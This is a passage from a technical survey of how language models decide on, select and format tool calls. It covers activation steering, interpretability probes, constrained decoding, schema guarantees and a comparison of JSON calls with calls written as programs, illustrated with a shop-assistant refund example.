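| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random vectors of the same length never turned a text reply into a call, so the vector's direction matters. But it doesn't fully control the decision, and in some models it shifts the decision much more effectively one way than the other. For Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral, the pairs used to compute the vector came from τ²-bench conversations instead of programming tasks, so their results are weaker evidence about transfer to a new setting.

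Suppressing calls is also weaker evidence than producing them, because almost any disturbance might stop a model from writing one particular token. Another test used requests that implied a need for a tool without telling the model to do anything, such as questions about whether something was true. Subtracting 1.5 times the vector removed all of Qwen3.5-9B's calls, but a random vector of the same length removed 73.8 percent of them. For Qwen3-8B, the random vector removed only 16.2 percent.

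### A tendency to call, and what suppresses it

The difference between two averages doesn't show whether action verbs make the model more likely to call the tool or analysis verbs make it less likely. With neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process", Qwen3-8B called the tool for 86.7 percent of the tasks, so it usually made the call even without an action verb.

To find the source of this tendency, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the text that the chat template places before the request. The table shows the average probability of the call token:

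| Text before the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role instructions, tool definition and pattern for writing a call | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| The same without the tool definition | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| The same without the pattern | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Only the pattern | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The tendency to call comes from the pattern. When only the pattern precedes the request, the model starts a call almost every time, even though the prompt defines no function to call. Adding the tool definition makes the model more selective. Part of that effect may come from the added length, because neutral text of the same length also lowered the probability of a call for analysis verbs, to 0.155. The researchers measured only the call token, so the model may still have written calls in some other form when the pattern was missing.

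The tendency to make unnecessary calls also depends on the message containing a task. An empty message, a greeting and an unrelated question produced no calls, though the researchers tried each only once. A customer's thank-you message might therefore not trigger an unnecessary call, but a question about the refund policy is more like the requests that do.

The suppression arises mainly in the feed-forward blocks of layers 20 to 23. Gong and colleagues analysed these with transcoders, networks that approximate the output of a feed-forward block as a sum of separate features. Features that were more active for analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active for action requests. One of the features more active for analysis requests responds most strongly to "discuss" and "explore", and promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". Switching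 off five suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the share of analysis requests with a call from 3.0 to 25.5 percent, while switching off five random features had no such effect. However, switching off the five suppressing features closed only about 9 percent of the gap between the hidden states, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

The network evidently compares the request with the available tools, rather than just following a list of verbs that forbid calls. When the only tool wrote files, "review" led to a call in 4 of 100 requests, compared with all 100 when the only tool submitted reviews. The comparison isn't very reliable, because "write" still triggered a call in 34 of 100 requests when the model could only submit reviews. VectraYX-600M's over-calling could come from a strong tendency to call tools and too little suppression of it, and training examples without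 a call might work by strengthening that suppression. Both are guesses, because Gong and colleagues tested neither that model nor the effect of training.

### Which tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied tool selection separately from the call decision. Their prompts already contain the start of a JSON call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model only has to pick a name. For each tool they averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over two or three example requests, which gives a tool vector. To steer from tool a to tool b, they changed the state for a new request as follows:

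h → h + α(v_b − v_a)

where v_a and v_b are the tool vectors and α is usually 0.7. In the shop, adding the difference between the vectors for issue_refund and get_order to the state for "Where is my order 4417?" might make the model write issue_refund.

Wu and colleagues tested steering on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using the 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools. With steering, the models produced the target tool's full name in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Without it, they named the target in at most 1 percent.

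The upper figure is close to the most this method could achieve. Steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the name, and four of the tools begin with "get". Steering therefore can't switch a request from one of these four to another, which rules out 12 pairs. It can switch a request for any of the other 11 tools to at most one of the four, which rules out another 33. That leaves 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79 percent.

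To test whether steering that acts only on the first token does more than raise the score of the target's name, Wu and colleagues compared it with a vector built directly from the weights that produce those scores. At the last layer of Qwen 3 4B, the score-raising vector switched 78 percent of a sample of pairs and the steering vector switched 67 percent. At layer 23, the steering vector switched 46 percent and the score-raising vector switched none, so part of the choice happens before the model turns its state into scores for names.

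Steering worked less well with real tools. On ToolBench, a collection of real APIs, the eight models named the target tool in only 23 to 37 percent of pairs, although they usually chose an API from the right group, such as finance. Steering from send_email to send_message failed in all 12 trials across three models. The tool vectors for such near-synonyms point in almost the same direction, so the difference between them provides little signal for steering.

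The model also has to fill in the new tool's arguments. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B towards a stock-price tool for the request "Set alarm for 7am", it filled in Apple's ticker symbol, a valid argument even though the request mentioned no company. Models wrote similar arguments when the researchers put the tool's name into the prompt instead, so they seem to fill in arguments based on the name. Attempts to steer an argument's value failed.

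### A planned call or the topic of the request

Tool vectors can also be used for reading. The researcher compares a new request's hidden state with every tool vector and takes the tool whose vector points in the most similar direction. Wu and colleagues did this on BFCL for base models, which have only had pre-training, and for their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Writes the right tool | Right tool read from the hidden state |
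| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |

It is tempting to conclude that the base models have already chosen the right tool and that fine-tuning only teaches them to write it down. Difficulty in starting the JSON isn't the whole explanation, since giving the Gemma base model the beginning of the answer didn't help. (Qwen 3 4B's base version wrote the right tool in 58 percent of cases anyway, and in 80 percent with that beginning.)

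But a small text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, identified the right tool in 81 percent of cases from the user's request alone, without seeing a list of tools or planning a call. A request about tomorrow's rain obviously needs a weather tool, so a hidden state that represents the topic is enough to score well. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that a probe could tell action requests from analysis requests after the first layer or two, because the verbs differ, but the state that controlled the call formed some 20 layers later.

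There is some evidence that the tool vectors contain more than the topic. In an airline test whose tools all share one subject, steering between them still worked in 52 percent of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44 percent for Qwen 3 4B. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the tools' names, steering in five of seven models produced the name printed in the list rather than the one a reader would expect. On ToolBench, however, the tool vectors seem to contain little besides the topic, because a vector built only from the average of each group of APIs succeeded and failed in exactly the same cases as the vector for the specific tool.

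This objection applies less to the decision whether to call, because both requests in a pair concern the same task. For tool selection, a better test would use requests where the model picks the wrong tool. If the state before the call resembles the wrong tool's vector, it probably reflects the planned call. If it resembles the right tool's vector, it probably reflects the topic.

None of this shows whether the states come from code. Gong and colleagues tested most of their models on programming tasks, but that doesn't show what formed the tool-call vector in training. In Wu and colleagues' study, tool vectors from a Gemma base model also worked on its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, with 78 to 93 percent of their usual accuracy in the middle layers. Part of the representation therefore predates instruction tuning, but the base model learned from prose as well as code. The most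 suggestive detail is a feature in layer 34 of Qwen3-8B that responds to the boundaries of tool definitions and makes the call token more likely. If it responded equally to brackets in ordinary program files, that would suggest that code helped to form it, but Gong and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Warnings before a wrong call

If hidden states show that a call is likely to be wrong, the runtime could hold back a refund call, for example, before it executes. Such a warning signal is usually measured by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

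Wu and colleagues predicted wrong tool choices by comparing how similar a request is to its two closest tool vectors. The model is more likely to choose wrongly when the gap between the two similarities is small. On four models, the gap predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for the model's own probabilities for the first token of the tool name. Its probabilities for the full names did about as well as the gap, but computing them took more than twice as long as processing the prompt.

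A fairly good AUROC can still come with many false alarms, because most calls are correct. Gemma 3 4B, with an AUROC of 0.76, made 20 errors in 495 calls. Suppose a threshold catches 11 of those errors and also flags a fifth of the correct calls. The runtime would stop 106 calls, 95 of them correct. Wu and colleagues did not set a threshold because the four models made only 13 to 61 errors each.

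Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, read the last layer of three models after each had written a call but before the call ran. They trained a small classifier for each model on calls to calculators and similar tools. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes the choice of non-existent or irrelevant tools from wrong, missing or invented arguments. The classifiers group all these errors together, along with cases where the model made up a result instead of calling the tool.

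| Model | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy if it approved every call | Wrong calls caught by the classifier | Wrong calls caught by comparing three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

For Qwen, approving every call would have been more accurate than using the classifier. Healy and colleagues claim that their classifier finds more errors than repeated attempts do on all three models, but the figures they compare average over right and wrong calls. For wrong calls alone, the classifier finds more only on Qwen. Its advantage is speed, since it needs no further attempts. Its scores may also be too high, because the results for two models cover all 2,411 calls, although the paper describes setting aside a fifth of them for testing.

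For argument values, the signal is much stronger. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, trained a probe on the hidden state just before the model writes a value:

r = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned numbers, σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1, and r is the estimated probability that the value will be correct. On data like its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability that the model gave to its own tokens. A schema check can't replace this, because in an audit of seven leading models only 2.1 percent of the failed calls broke the schema.

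Yu and colleagues also used the probe to choose training examples. Five open models, fine-tuned on a small set of correct answers, filled in 51.6 percent of calls exactly right across seven datasets. Adding all the answers the models generated for further requests to the training set raised this to 53.9 percent, while adding only those the probe rated highly raised it to 59.6 percent.

The probe works only for the dataset, model and sampling temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) it was trained on. This may be because it partly recognises kinds of parameters that the model usually gets wrong, instead of detecting an error in a particular value. A shop would have to collect its own calls, have someone mark which values were right, and train a new probe whenever it changed the model.

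## Forcing valid syntax during generation

The serving software picks each token, so it can exclude any that would break the required format. This technique, called constrained decoding, needs no retraining and can enforce the rules about brackets and quotes that a model otherwise learns from code.

### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

The software first turns the tool definitions into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid call. For the shop's two tools, with calls in JSON, the grammar could look like this:

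```text
call   → {"name": "get_order", "arguments": lookup}
         or {"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": refund}
lookup → {"order_id": string}
refund → {"order_id": string, "amount": number}
```

The software builds a state machine from the grammar. Each state stands for a position in a partly written call, and each character that may come next leads to another state. According to *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), the software permits a token if its characters lead from the current state to one from which a valid ending is still possible.

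Let aₜ(v) be 1 if token v passes this test at step t, and 0 otherwise. The software then picks the next token from

q(v | x, c₁…cₜ₋₁) = aₜ(v) p(v | x, c₁…cₜ₋₁) / Σᵤ aₜ(u) p(u | x, c₁…cₜ₋₁)

The list of zeros and ones is called a mask. In practice, the software sets the logits of blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero and rescales the others.

Suppose the model has just written its call token and assigns these invented probabilities to the next one:

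| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `{"` | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| `{` | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| `get` | 0.20 | 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 |

The token `get` would begin a Python-style call, which this grammar doesn't allow. The most likely token, `{"`, covers two symbols of the grammar, the opening bracket and the quotation mark before the key. Tokens often cover more than one symbol because, as *SGLang* (2023) points out, constraints describe characters while models generate tokens, and the two don't match one to one. In an example from *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the token `oo(` completes the function name `foo` and opens its parameter list.

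The rest of the call continues in the same way:

| Text so far | Some permitted tokens | Some blocked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `{"` | `name` | `function`, `order` |
| `{"name": "` | `get`, `issue` | `fetch`, `track` |
| `… {"order_id": "` | `4417`, `4471`, `mug` | An unescaped line break |
| `… {"order_id": "4417` | `"`, `"}}`, `0` | `",`, `"}}}` |

The mask would have prevented the small Llama model from writing "function" where its format required "name". But it permits both 4471 and 4417, regardless of which is correct. It even permits "mug", because "digits only" is in the parameter's description, which the grammar doesn't include. To enforce digits, the developer would have to add a pattern to the schema.

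### Nested structures and masks computed in advance

A state machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. The shop's calls never have more than two objects open at once, so a state machine can handle them with separate states for each depth. But if a parameter accepts any JSON, or a menu whose entries can contain further menus, there is no maximum depth. The software then needs a pushdown automaton, a state machine with a stack. It puts a marker on the stack when a structure opens and removes it when the structure closes. The token `"}}` closes a string and two objects, so the software has to look down the stack to check that two objects are open.

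Checking every token at every step would be slow, since GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000. For machines without a stack, Willard and Louf work out the permitted tokens for each state before generation starts. During generation, the software only looks up the current state, which takes the same time on average regardless of vocabulary size.

The software can't prepare a list for every possible stack, because there are infinitely many. However, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that the top of the stack is enough to judge most tokens. Only tokens that finish one rule and continue in the rule around it, as `"}}` does, depend on the rest of the stack. For general JSON and Llama 3.1, this left 1,134 tokens to check during generation. Working out in advance what can follow each rule reduced that number to 120.

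These and other improvements cut the time for computing a mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds per token. The processor can also prepare the mask while the graphics chip runs the model. On an Nvidia H100, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took 6.2 milliseconds per token without a JSON schema and 6.3 with one. With 16 requests at a time, the figures were 9.0 and 9.2.

Agents make this harder because the list of tools can change with each request and much of a reply is ordinary text. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it starts a call, such as `<function=get_weather`. The software then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call ends. It also reuses masks for parts that different sets of tools share. Li and colleagues, who developed the engine, report that it prepares grammars more than six times faster than earlier engines, with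 almost no delay overall.

This arrangement leaves the model to decide whether to make a call. *Strict tool calling*, from the documentation for mistral.rs (a program for running language models), explains that strict mode constrains the arguments of any call the model makes but doesn't force it to make one. Developers can force a call with a separate setting, which OpenAI and mistral.rs both name `tool_choice`. This setting would make a model like VectraYX-1B produce calls, but it would also force a call when a customer only says thank you.

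In a test by Dong and colleagues, masking raised the share of syntactically correct function calls from Llama 3.1 8B from 62 to 100 percent. Without masking, the model often added explanations around the JSON or used the wrong type for a value. The test measured only syntax, so it doesn't show how many of the newly valid calls were right.

### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, but it can still distort the choice between complete outputs. Suppose issue_refund has a third parameter, the reason, which must be "not delivered" or "damaged". A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The model would most likely write "not usable", so it gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and "damaged" 0.1. After "not", it gives "delivered" a probability of only 0.01.

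| First token of the reason | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Chosen with masking | Share of the model's valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| damaged | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 92% |

The mask allows "not" because one valid reason begins with it. The model must then continue with "delivered", so nine out of ten refunds have the wrong reason. If the model wrote freely and the software kept only valid outputs, "not delivered" would make up about 8 percent of the kept outputs (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1)).

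To preserve the model's own distribution, the software would have to use

q*(v) = p(v) g(v) / Σᵤ p(u) g(u)

where g(v) is the probability that the model, writing freely after v, would finish with a valid output. Ordinary masking replaces g(v) with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely it is. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives all five-digit strings of zeros and ones the same probability, and the grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion also affects common systems for speculative decoding, a method of speeding up generation in which a cheaper model drafts tokens for the main model to check.

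The distortion disappears if the model would write valid syntax anyway, because g(v) is then 1 for every permitted token. Syntax learned from code or fine-tuning therefore still matters when the software enforces the format. The model also needs to know which format to write. In OpenAI's older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, a model that isn't told to write JSON may produce spaces and line breaks until it reaches the token limit, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*. The mask doesn't prevent this because JSON allows blank space between its elements.

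Rejection sampling avoids the distortion by letting the model write freely and discarding outputs until one is valid. In the refund example, this would take about nine attempts on average. In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed a less wasteful method, grammar-aligned decoding, which estimates g(v) from earlier attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes their algorithm as starting with estimates that are too high and lowering them as it finds invalid continuations. After one attempt that began with "not", it would have found that 99 percent of the probability there leads to invalid reasons, and would choose "damaged" 92 percent of the time from then on. Real grammars have far more branches, so the estimates may take many attempts to become accurate, which is a lot of computation for a shop that needs just one call.

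Developers can instead train the model for the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without reference answers. A frozen copy of a model scores each output by how likely the output is given the input, and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training raised the scores of constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points without slowing generation. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sampling methods that generate ten times as much text.

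### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared answers in ordinary language with answers in a prescribed format. The strictest condition used JSON mode, a milder one asked for the format in the prompt, and the mildest had the model answer in ordinary language and then convert its answer. Strict formats tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks, while converting afterward made almost no difference for most models. But Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better with JSON mode on DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis, possibly because the format restricted the answers it could give.

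Later that year Will Kurt published a rebuttal for .txt, the company behind Outlines, Willard and Louf's software for constrained decoding. He argued that the comparison had used worse prompts for structured answers than for free ones. When he repeated the reasoning tests on a Llama model with better-matched prompts, structured answers scored slightly higher. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but the objection is sound, since a comparison with different prompts can't isolate the effect of the format.

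Differences in where the model can reason probably explain part of the disagreement. If the answer is the first field in the JSON, the model has to write it before any explanation, so the order of fields can affect accuracy. OpenAI's service writes fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation comes after a required answer even if the developer listed the explanation first.

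The dispute matters less for function calls than it did in 2024, because models can now reason in ordinary text before they begin a call. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* confirms that the company's grammars don't apply to that reasoning. The 2024 results are still a good reason not to force a model to start its reply with a call.

### What providers guarantee

When OpenAI introduced strict mode in 2024, its new GPT-4o model matched complex schemas in 100 percent of the company's own tests, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40 percent. But *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand such schemas better, so masking wasn't the only difference.

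A guarantee also covers only the schemas that the software supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested OpenAI, Gemini and four open systems, including XGrammar and Outlines, on about 10,000 schemas from real use. It found gaps in what they could handle. The current documentation for the two services with the most detailed rules shows that they still differ:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
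| Optional parameters | None, but a required parameter can accept null | Up to 24 across all strict schemas in a request |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No |
| Schemas that contain themselves | Yes | No |
| Some limits on size | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting | 20 strict tools per request, 180 seconds to compile |
| Stated exceptions | Refusals, output cut off at the token limit | The same, and capital letters in fixed values |

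Both companies reject schemas with unsupported features, so developers find out about the problem before customers do. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* also guarantees that the model names an existing tool. Google's *Structured output* promises that Gemini's responses follow the developer's schema. OpenAI's strict mode has a further exception, as it is disabled when a fine-tuned model writes several calls in one turn.

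A strict schema can also hide a mistake. Suppose a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number. An unconstrained model might leave order_id out of the call, and the runtime would detect the omission. Under a strict schema, the model can't finish the call without a value for order_id, so it may invent one. OpenAI warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values, and suggests telling the model what to write in such cases. Allowing null would also help, as long as the runtime then asks the customer for the number instead of running the function.

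Willard and Louf's paper contains an early example of a valid but wrong answer. They asked a GPT-2 model when Noam Chomsky was born, and it wrote "in about 1895". When they constrained it to a year beginning with 19, it wrote 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

In the shop, the equivalent would be this call:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 240}}
```

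The tool exists and both arguments have the right type, so the call passes, although the customer meant order 4417 and paid 24 euros. With OpenAI's service, the developer could set a maximum of 100 euros in the schema, but the right maximum is different for every order. The runtime could also permit only the customer's own order numbers, but it would then have to compile a new grammar for each customer. When the application already knows the order, OpenAI recommends removing the parameter and supplying the order number in code. That prevents a refund on the wrong order, but a schema still can't show whether the customer is entitled to the money or whether anyone has approved the amount.

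## Calls written as JSON and calls written as programs

In source code, a function call looks like get_order("4417"), often inside a loop or a condition, and programmers rarely write one as a JSON object. If models learn to call functions from such code, they might make better calls when they can write code too. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that uses the tools as functions, and the runtime executes it.

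### Ten orders in both formats

Suppose a business customer asks the shop's assistant how much it paid for orders 4411 to 4420 together. With JSON tool calling, the model writes ten calls, beginning with these:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4411"}}
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4412"}}
```

The runtime returns ten records, each with a status, two dates and a price. All of them enter the context, and the model has to pick out the ten prices and add them up by predicting tokens. With programmatic tool calling, it writes this instead:

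```python
total = 0
for number in range(4411, 4421):
    order = get_order(order_id=str(number))
    total += order["paid"]
print(total)
```

Each get_order still queries the shop's database, but the record goes to the running program. The model receives only what the program prints.

| | JSON | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes | Ten calls | One program |
| The model reads | Ten records | One number |
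| The prices are added up by | The model | Python |
| Runs of the model | Two, or eleven with one call at a time | Two |

If each record takes perhaps 50 tokens, the program saves about 500 tokens here, which hardly matters. With a thousand orders, it would save 50,000. The saving disappears when the model has to read each result before deciding what to do next, for example whether a complaint justifies a refund.

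The model also has to write the code that reads a result before it has seen the result. The shop's definition of get_order describes the order number but not the record it returns, so the model would have to guess that the price is under "paid". If it wrote order["total"], the program would stop with an error. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, therefore advises developers to describe their tools' output in detail.

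Calls written as programs can still use JSON. In Anthropic's system, the model passes the program as a JSON argument in a call to a code-execution tool. A JSON string can't contain a literal line break, so the model writes `\n`, which the parser turns back into a line break. Some models get this wrong, and their programs then don't run.

### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, called their version CodeAct. They expected models to find it natural because pre-training includes so much code. To test this, they first used tasks that need only one call, where loops and variables bring no advantage. The models had to write the call in Python, in JSON or in a fixed text pattern. These are the percentages of correct calls for three of the 17 models:

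| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | 38.1 | 8.5 | 37.3 |
| Code Llama Instruct, 13 billion | 11.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4, version of November 2023 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 73.4 |

Python was the best format for eight models. JSON consistently did poorly with the open models but did well with the proprietary ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that companies had fine-tuned the proprietary models for JSON.

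The results for the two Llama models don't fit well with the explanation that Python calls work better because models train on so much code. Meta trained Code Llama on much more code than Llama 2, yet Python beat JSON by only 4 points in Code Llama, compared with almost 30 in Llama 2. Plain text worked about as well as Python in both models. The models also differ in their instruction training, so these results don't refute the explanation, but JSON seems to have been unusually hard for Llama 2, rather than Python especially easy.

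The second test had 82 tasks that usually need several tools. GPT-4 solved 74.4 percent of them with code and 52.4 percent with JSON, and it needed an average of 5.5 rounds with code and 7.6 with JSON. Code scored highest for 12 of the 17 models, counting two ties, one of them between three scores of zero. Conversations ended after ten rounds, and a JSON action apparently contained only one call, so a model could run out of rounds on a long task. A model that can write parallel calls is at less of a disadvantage with JSON.

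### Fourteen models in 2026

The models in that study are now old. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison with 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks from the fourth version of BFCL. So that models could write their calls as programs, they turned each tool definition into a Python function with typed parameters. A task counted as solved if the model's output included every required call with the right arguments.

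Programs matched or beat JSON in 11 models. The five from Anthropic gained between 0 and 6.5 points. OpenAI's results were far more uneven:

| Model | Version | JSON | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | August 2025 | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
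| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 72.2% | 82.8% |

The average over all 14 models was 78.6 percent with JSON and 77.0 percent with programs. Without the three models that fell sharply, programs would be ahead by about 4 percentage points.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from writing calls as programs is less impressive than it looks. With JSON it scored almost 10 points below GPT-4o, a much older model, and with programs it only matched GPT-4o's JSON score. The JSON test evidently suited the newer model badly, and the paper doesn't explain why.

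GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini all failed because their programs contained a backslash and an n where the line breaks should have been, which caused a syntax error in Python. This probably also explains much of the loss on tasks with several independent calls, which usually need more than one line. On these tasks, the average fell from 85.5 percent with JSON to 71.4 percent with programs, and from 66.1 to 56.8 percent on such requests from real users. Patel and colleagues say the gap narrows without the three models, but they don't say by how much.

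The paper presents the line breaks as a gap in the models' abilities, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini both scored 100 percent with programs in a separate test with 7 to 48 independent calls. In the paper's printed examples from the main test, the model had to put its Python inside a quoted shell command, which was itself an argument of a tool call. In the examples from the separate tests, it passed the Python directly to a tool. The models may therefore have known how to write the program but made mistakes with the nested quoting. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 also failed at many chains of calls, where its score fell from 98.1 to 40.4 percent.

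Three OpenAI models had trouble with line breaks. This is a simpler account of the results than Patel and colleagues' conclusion that success with programs depends on a model's generation. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the three, is a counterexample to that conclusion because it came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't have the fault. There is also no trend by generation among the Anthropic models.

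### Functions that return nothing new

All the functions in this comparison were stubs, which return their own arguments. The tests therefore measure whether a model can write the right calls, but not whether its program handles real results correctly. That limits the test of chained calls most, since it is supposed to show how well programs pass a result from one function to the next. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then for the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. The model's program called the first function, calculated the circumference itself and passed its own number to the second:

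```python
f1 = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
circ = 2 * math.pi * 7
f2 = geometry_square_perimeter(side=circ)
```

This works because the model has learned the formula. It hasn't learned what a customer paid for order 4417, so a program that refunds the right amount has to take it from the order's record. The chaining test doesn't show whether the models can write such a program.

Patel and colleagues' results don't clearly favour programs. Seven of the 14 models did worse with programs than with JSON. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8 to 96.2 percent with programs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5 to 73.1, although they report that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with programs as with JSON in every additional test. They also report that programs led by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, but only about ten of the 52 tasks are that long.

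Another test added irrelevant tool definitions until there were 128 in the context. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points with JSON and rose by 5.5 with programs. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but the three models with the line-break fault account for nearly all of the rise. JSON was also more accurate on average, with 84 percent against 73 for programs before the definitions were added and 81 against 78 afterward.

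Programs had the clearest advantage when a task needed very many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote up to 70 parallel JSON calls without omissions, but always left some out when a task needed 100. It completed all 100 when it wrote a program. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all 100 in JSON, so the limit isn't inherent to JSON. Programs also used fewer tokens once a task needed more than about 26 calls.

A lead of about 4 points in the models without the fault is weak evidence for a link between code and calling. All these models were trained on plenty of code, and probably on plenty of JSON calls too. Training two copies of one model for the same length of time, one on each format, would be a more informative comparison.

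### Lists of yes and no

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, went in the opposite direction and removed the code-like syntax. Their prompt asks the model to think first and then write yes or no after the name of every tool. For the shop, the output might look like this:

```text
Thinking: The customer wants to know where a parcel is.
Order lookup – YES
Refund – NO
Assessment finished.
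```

A simple program reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and a second step writes the reply. The test used 16 invented messages to a music venue's customer service, which had seven tools, and 16 to a mental-health assistant, which had eight. Johnson and colleagues ran each message five times with each of two versions of the prompt on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. That made 6,400 trials, half with the models' ordinary tool calling and half with the lists. The models chose exactly the right set of tools in 69.1 percent of trials with ordinary calls and 87.5 percent with the lists. All ten models improved. GPT-5 rose from 86 to 92 percent and Kimi K2 from 40 to 90 percent.

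So code-like syntax isn't always the best way to choose a tool. But the syntax may not have caused the errors, because the list also makes the model consider every tool and separates the choice from the reply. Of the 32 messages, 14 required several tools at once, so a model that called one tool and waited for its result before calling the next would have failed those, although that is a reasonable way to work. Johnson and colleagues found that these messages failed more often with ordinary calls. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 extensively on tool use, so its 40 percent may reflect the test or the hosting service more than the model.

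More importantly, none of the tools had parameters. The shop's assistant has to choose the order lookup and also pass it the number 4417, which a list of yes and no answers can't include. Plain language may suit choosing a tool, since that is close to answering a question in English, but the experiment didn't test filling in arguments, which is closer to programming.

### The context cost of tool definitions

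Tool definitions take up context before the model does any work. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which 58 definitions from five MCP servers use about 55,000 tokens. The company has seen definitions use 134,000 tokens in its own systems. Developers can reduce this without having the model write its calls as programs, by giving it a search tool and loading only the definitions it finds. Anthropic reports that this cut initial context use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 in one setup with more than 50 tools. It also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent in an internal test with many tools.

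Cloudflare's Code Mode feature combines search with programs. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server for the company's whole API, which has over 2,500 operations. The model sees two tools, search and execute, and writes JavaScript for both. Carey puts their definitions at about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if every operation were a separate tool. The comparison favors Code Mode, because hardly any model could load 1.17 million tokens, and the 1,000 tokens don't include the programs or the search results.

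### What the developers claim

Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, an earlier Cloudflare post with the same main title, say that models can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when they can write code. They attribute this to models having seen code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. They give no measurements, and the point about tool calls has become less convincing because developers now generate tool conversations on a large scale, as with Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon.

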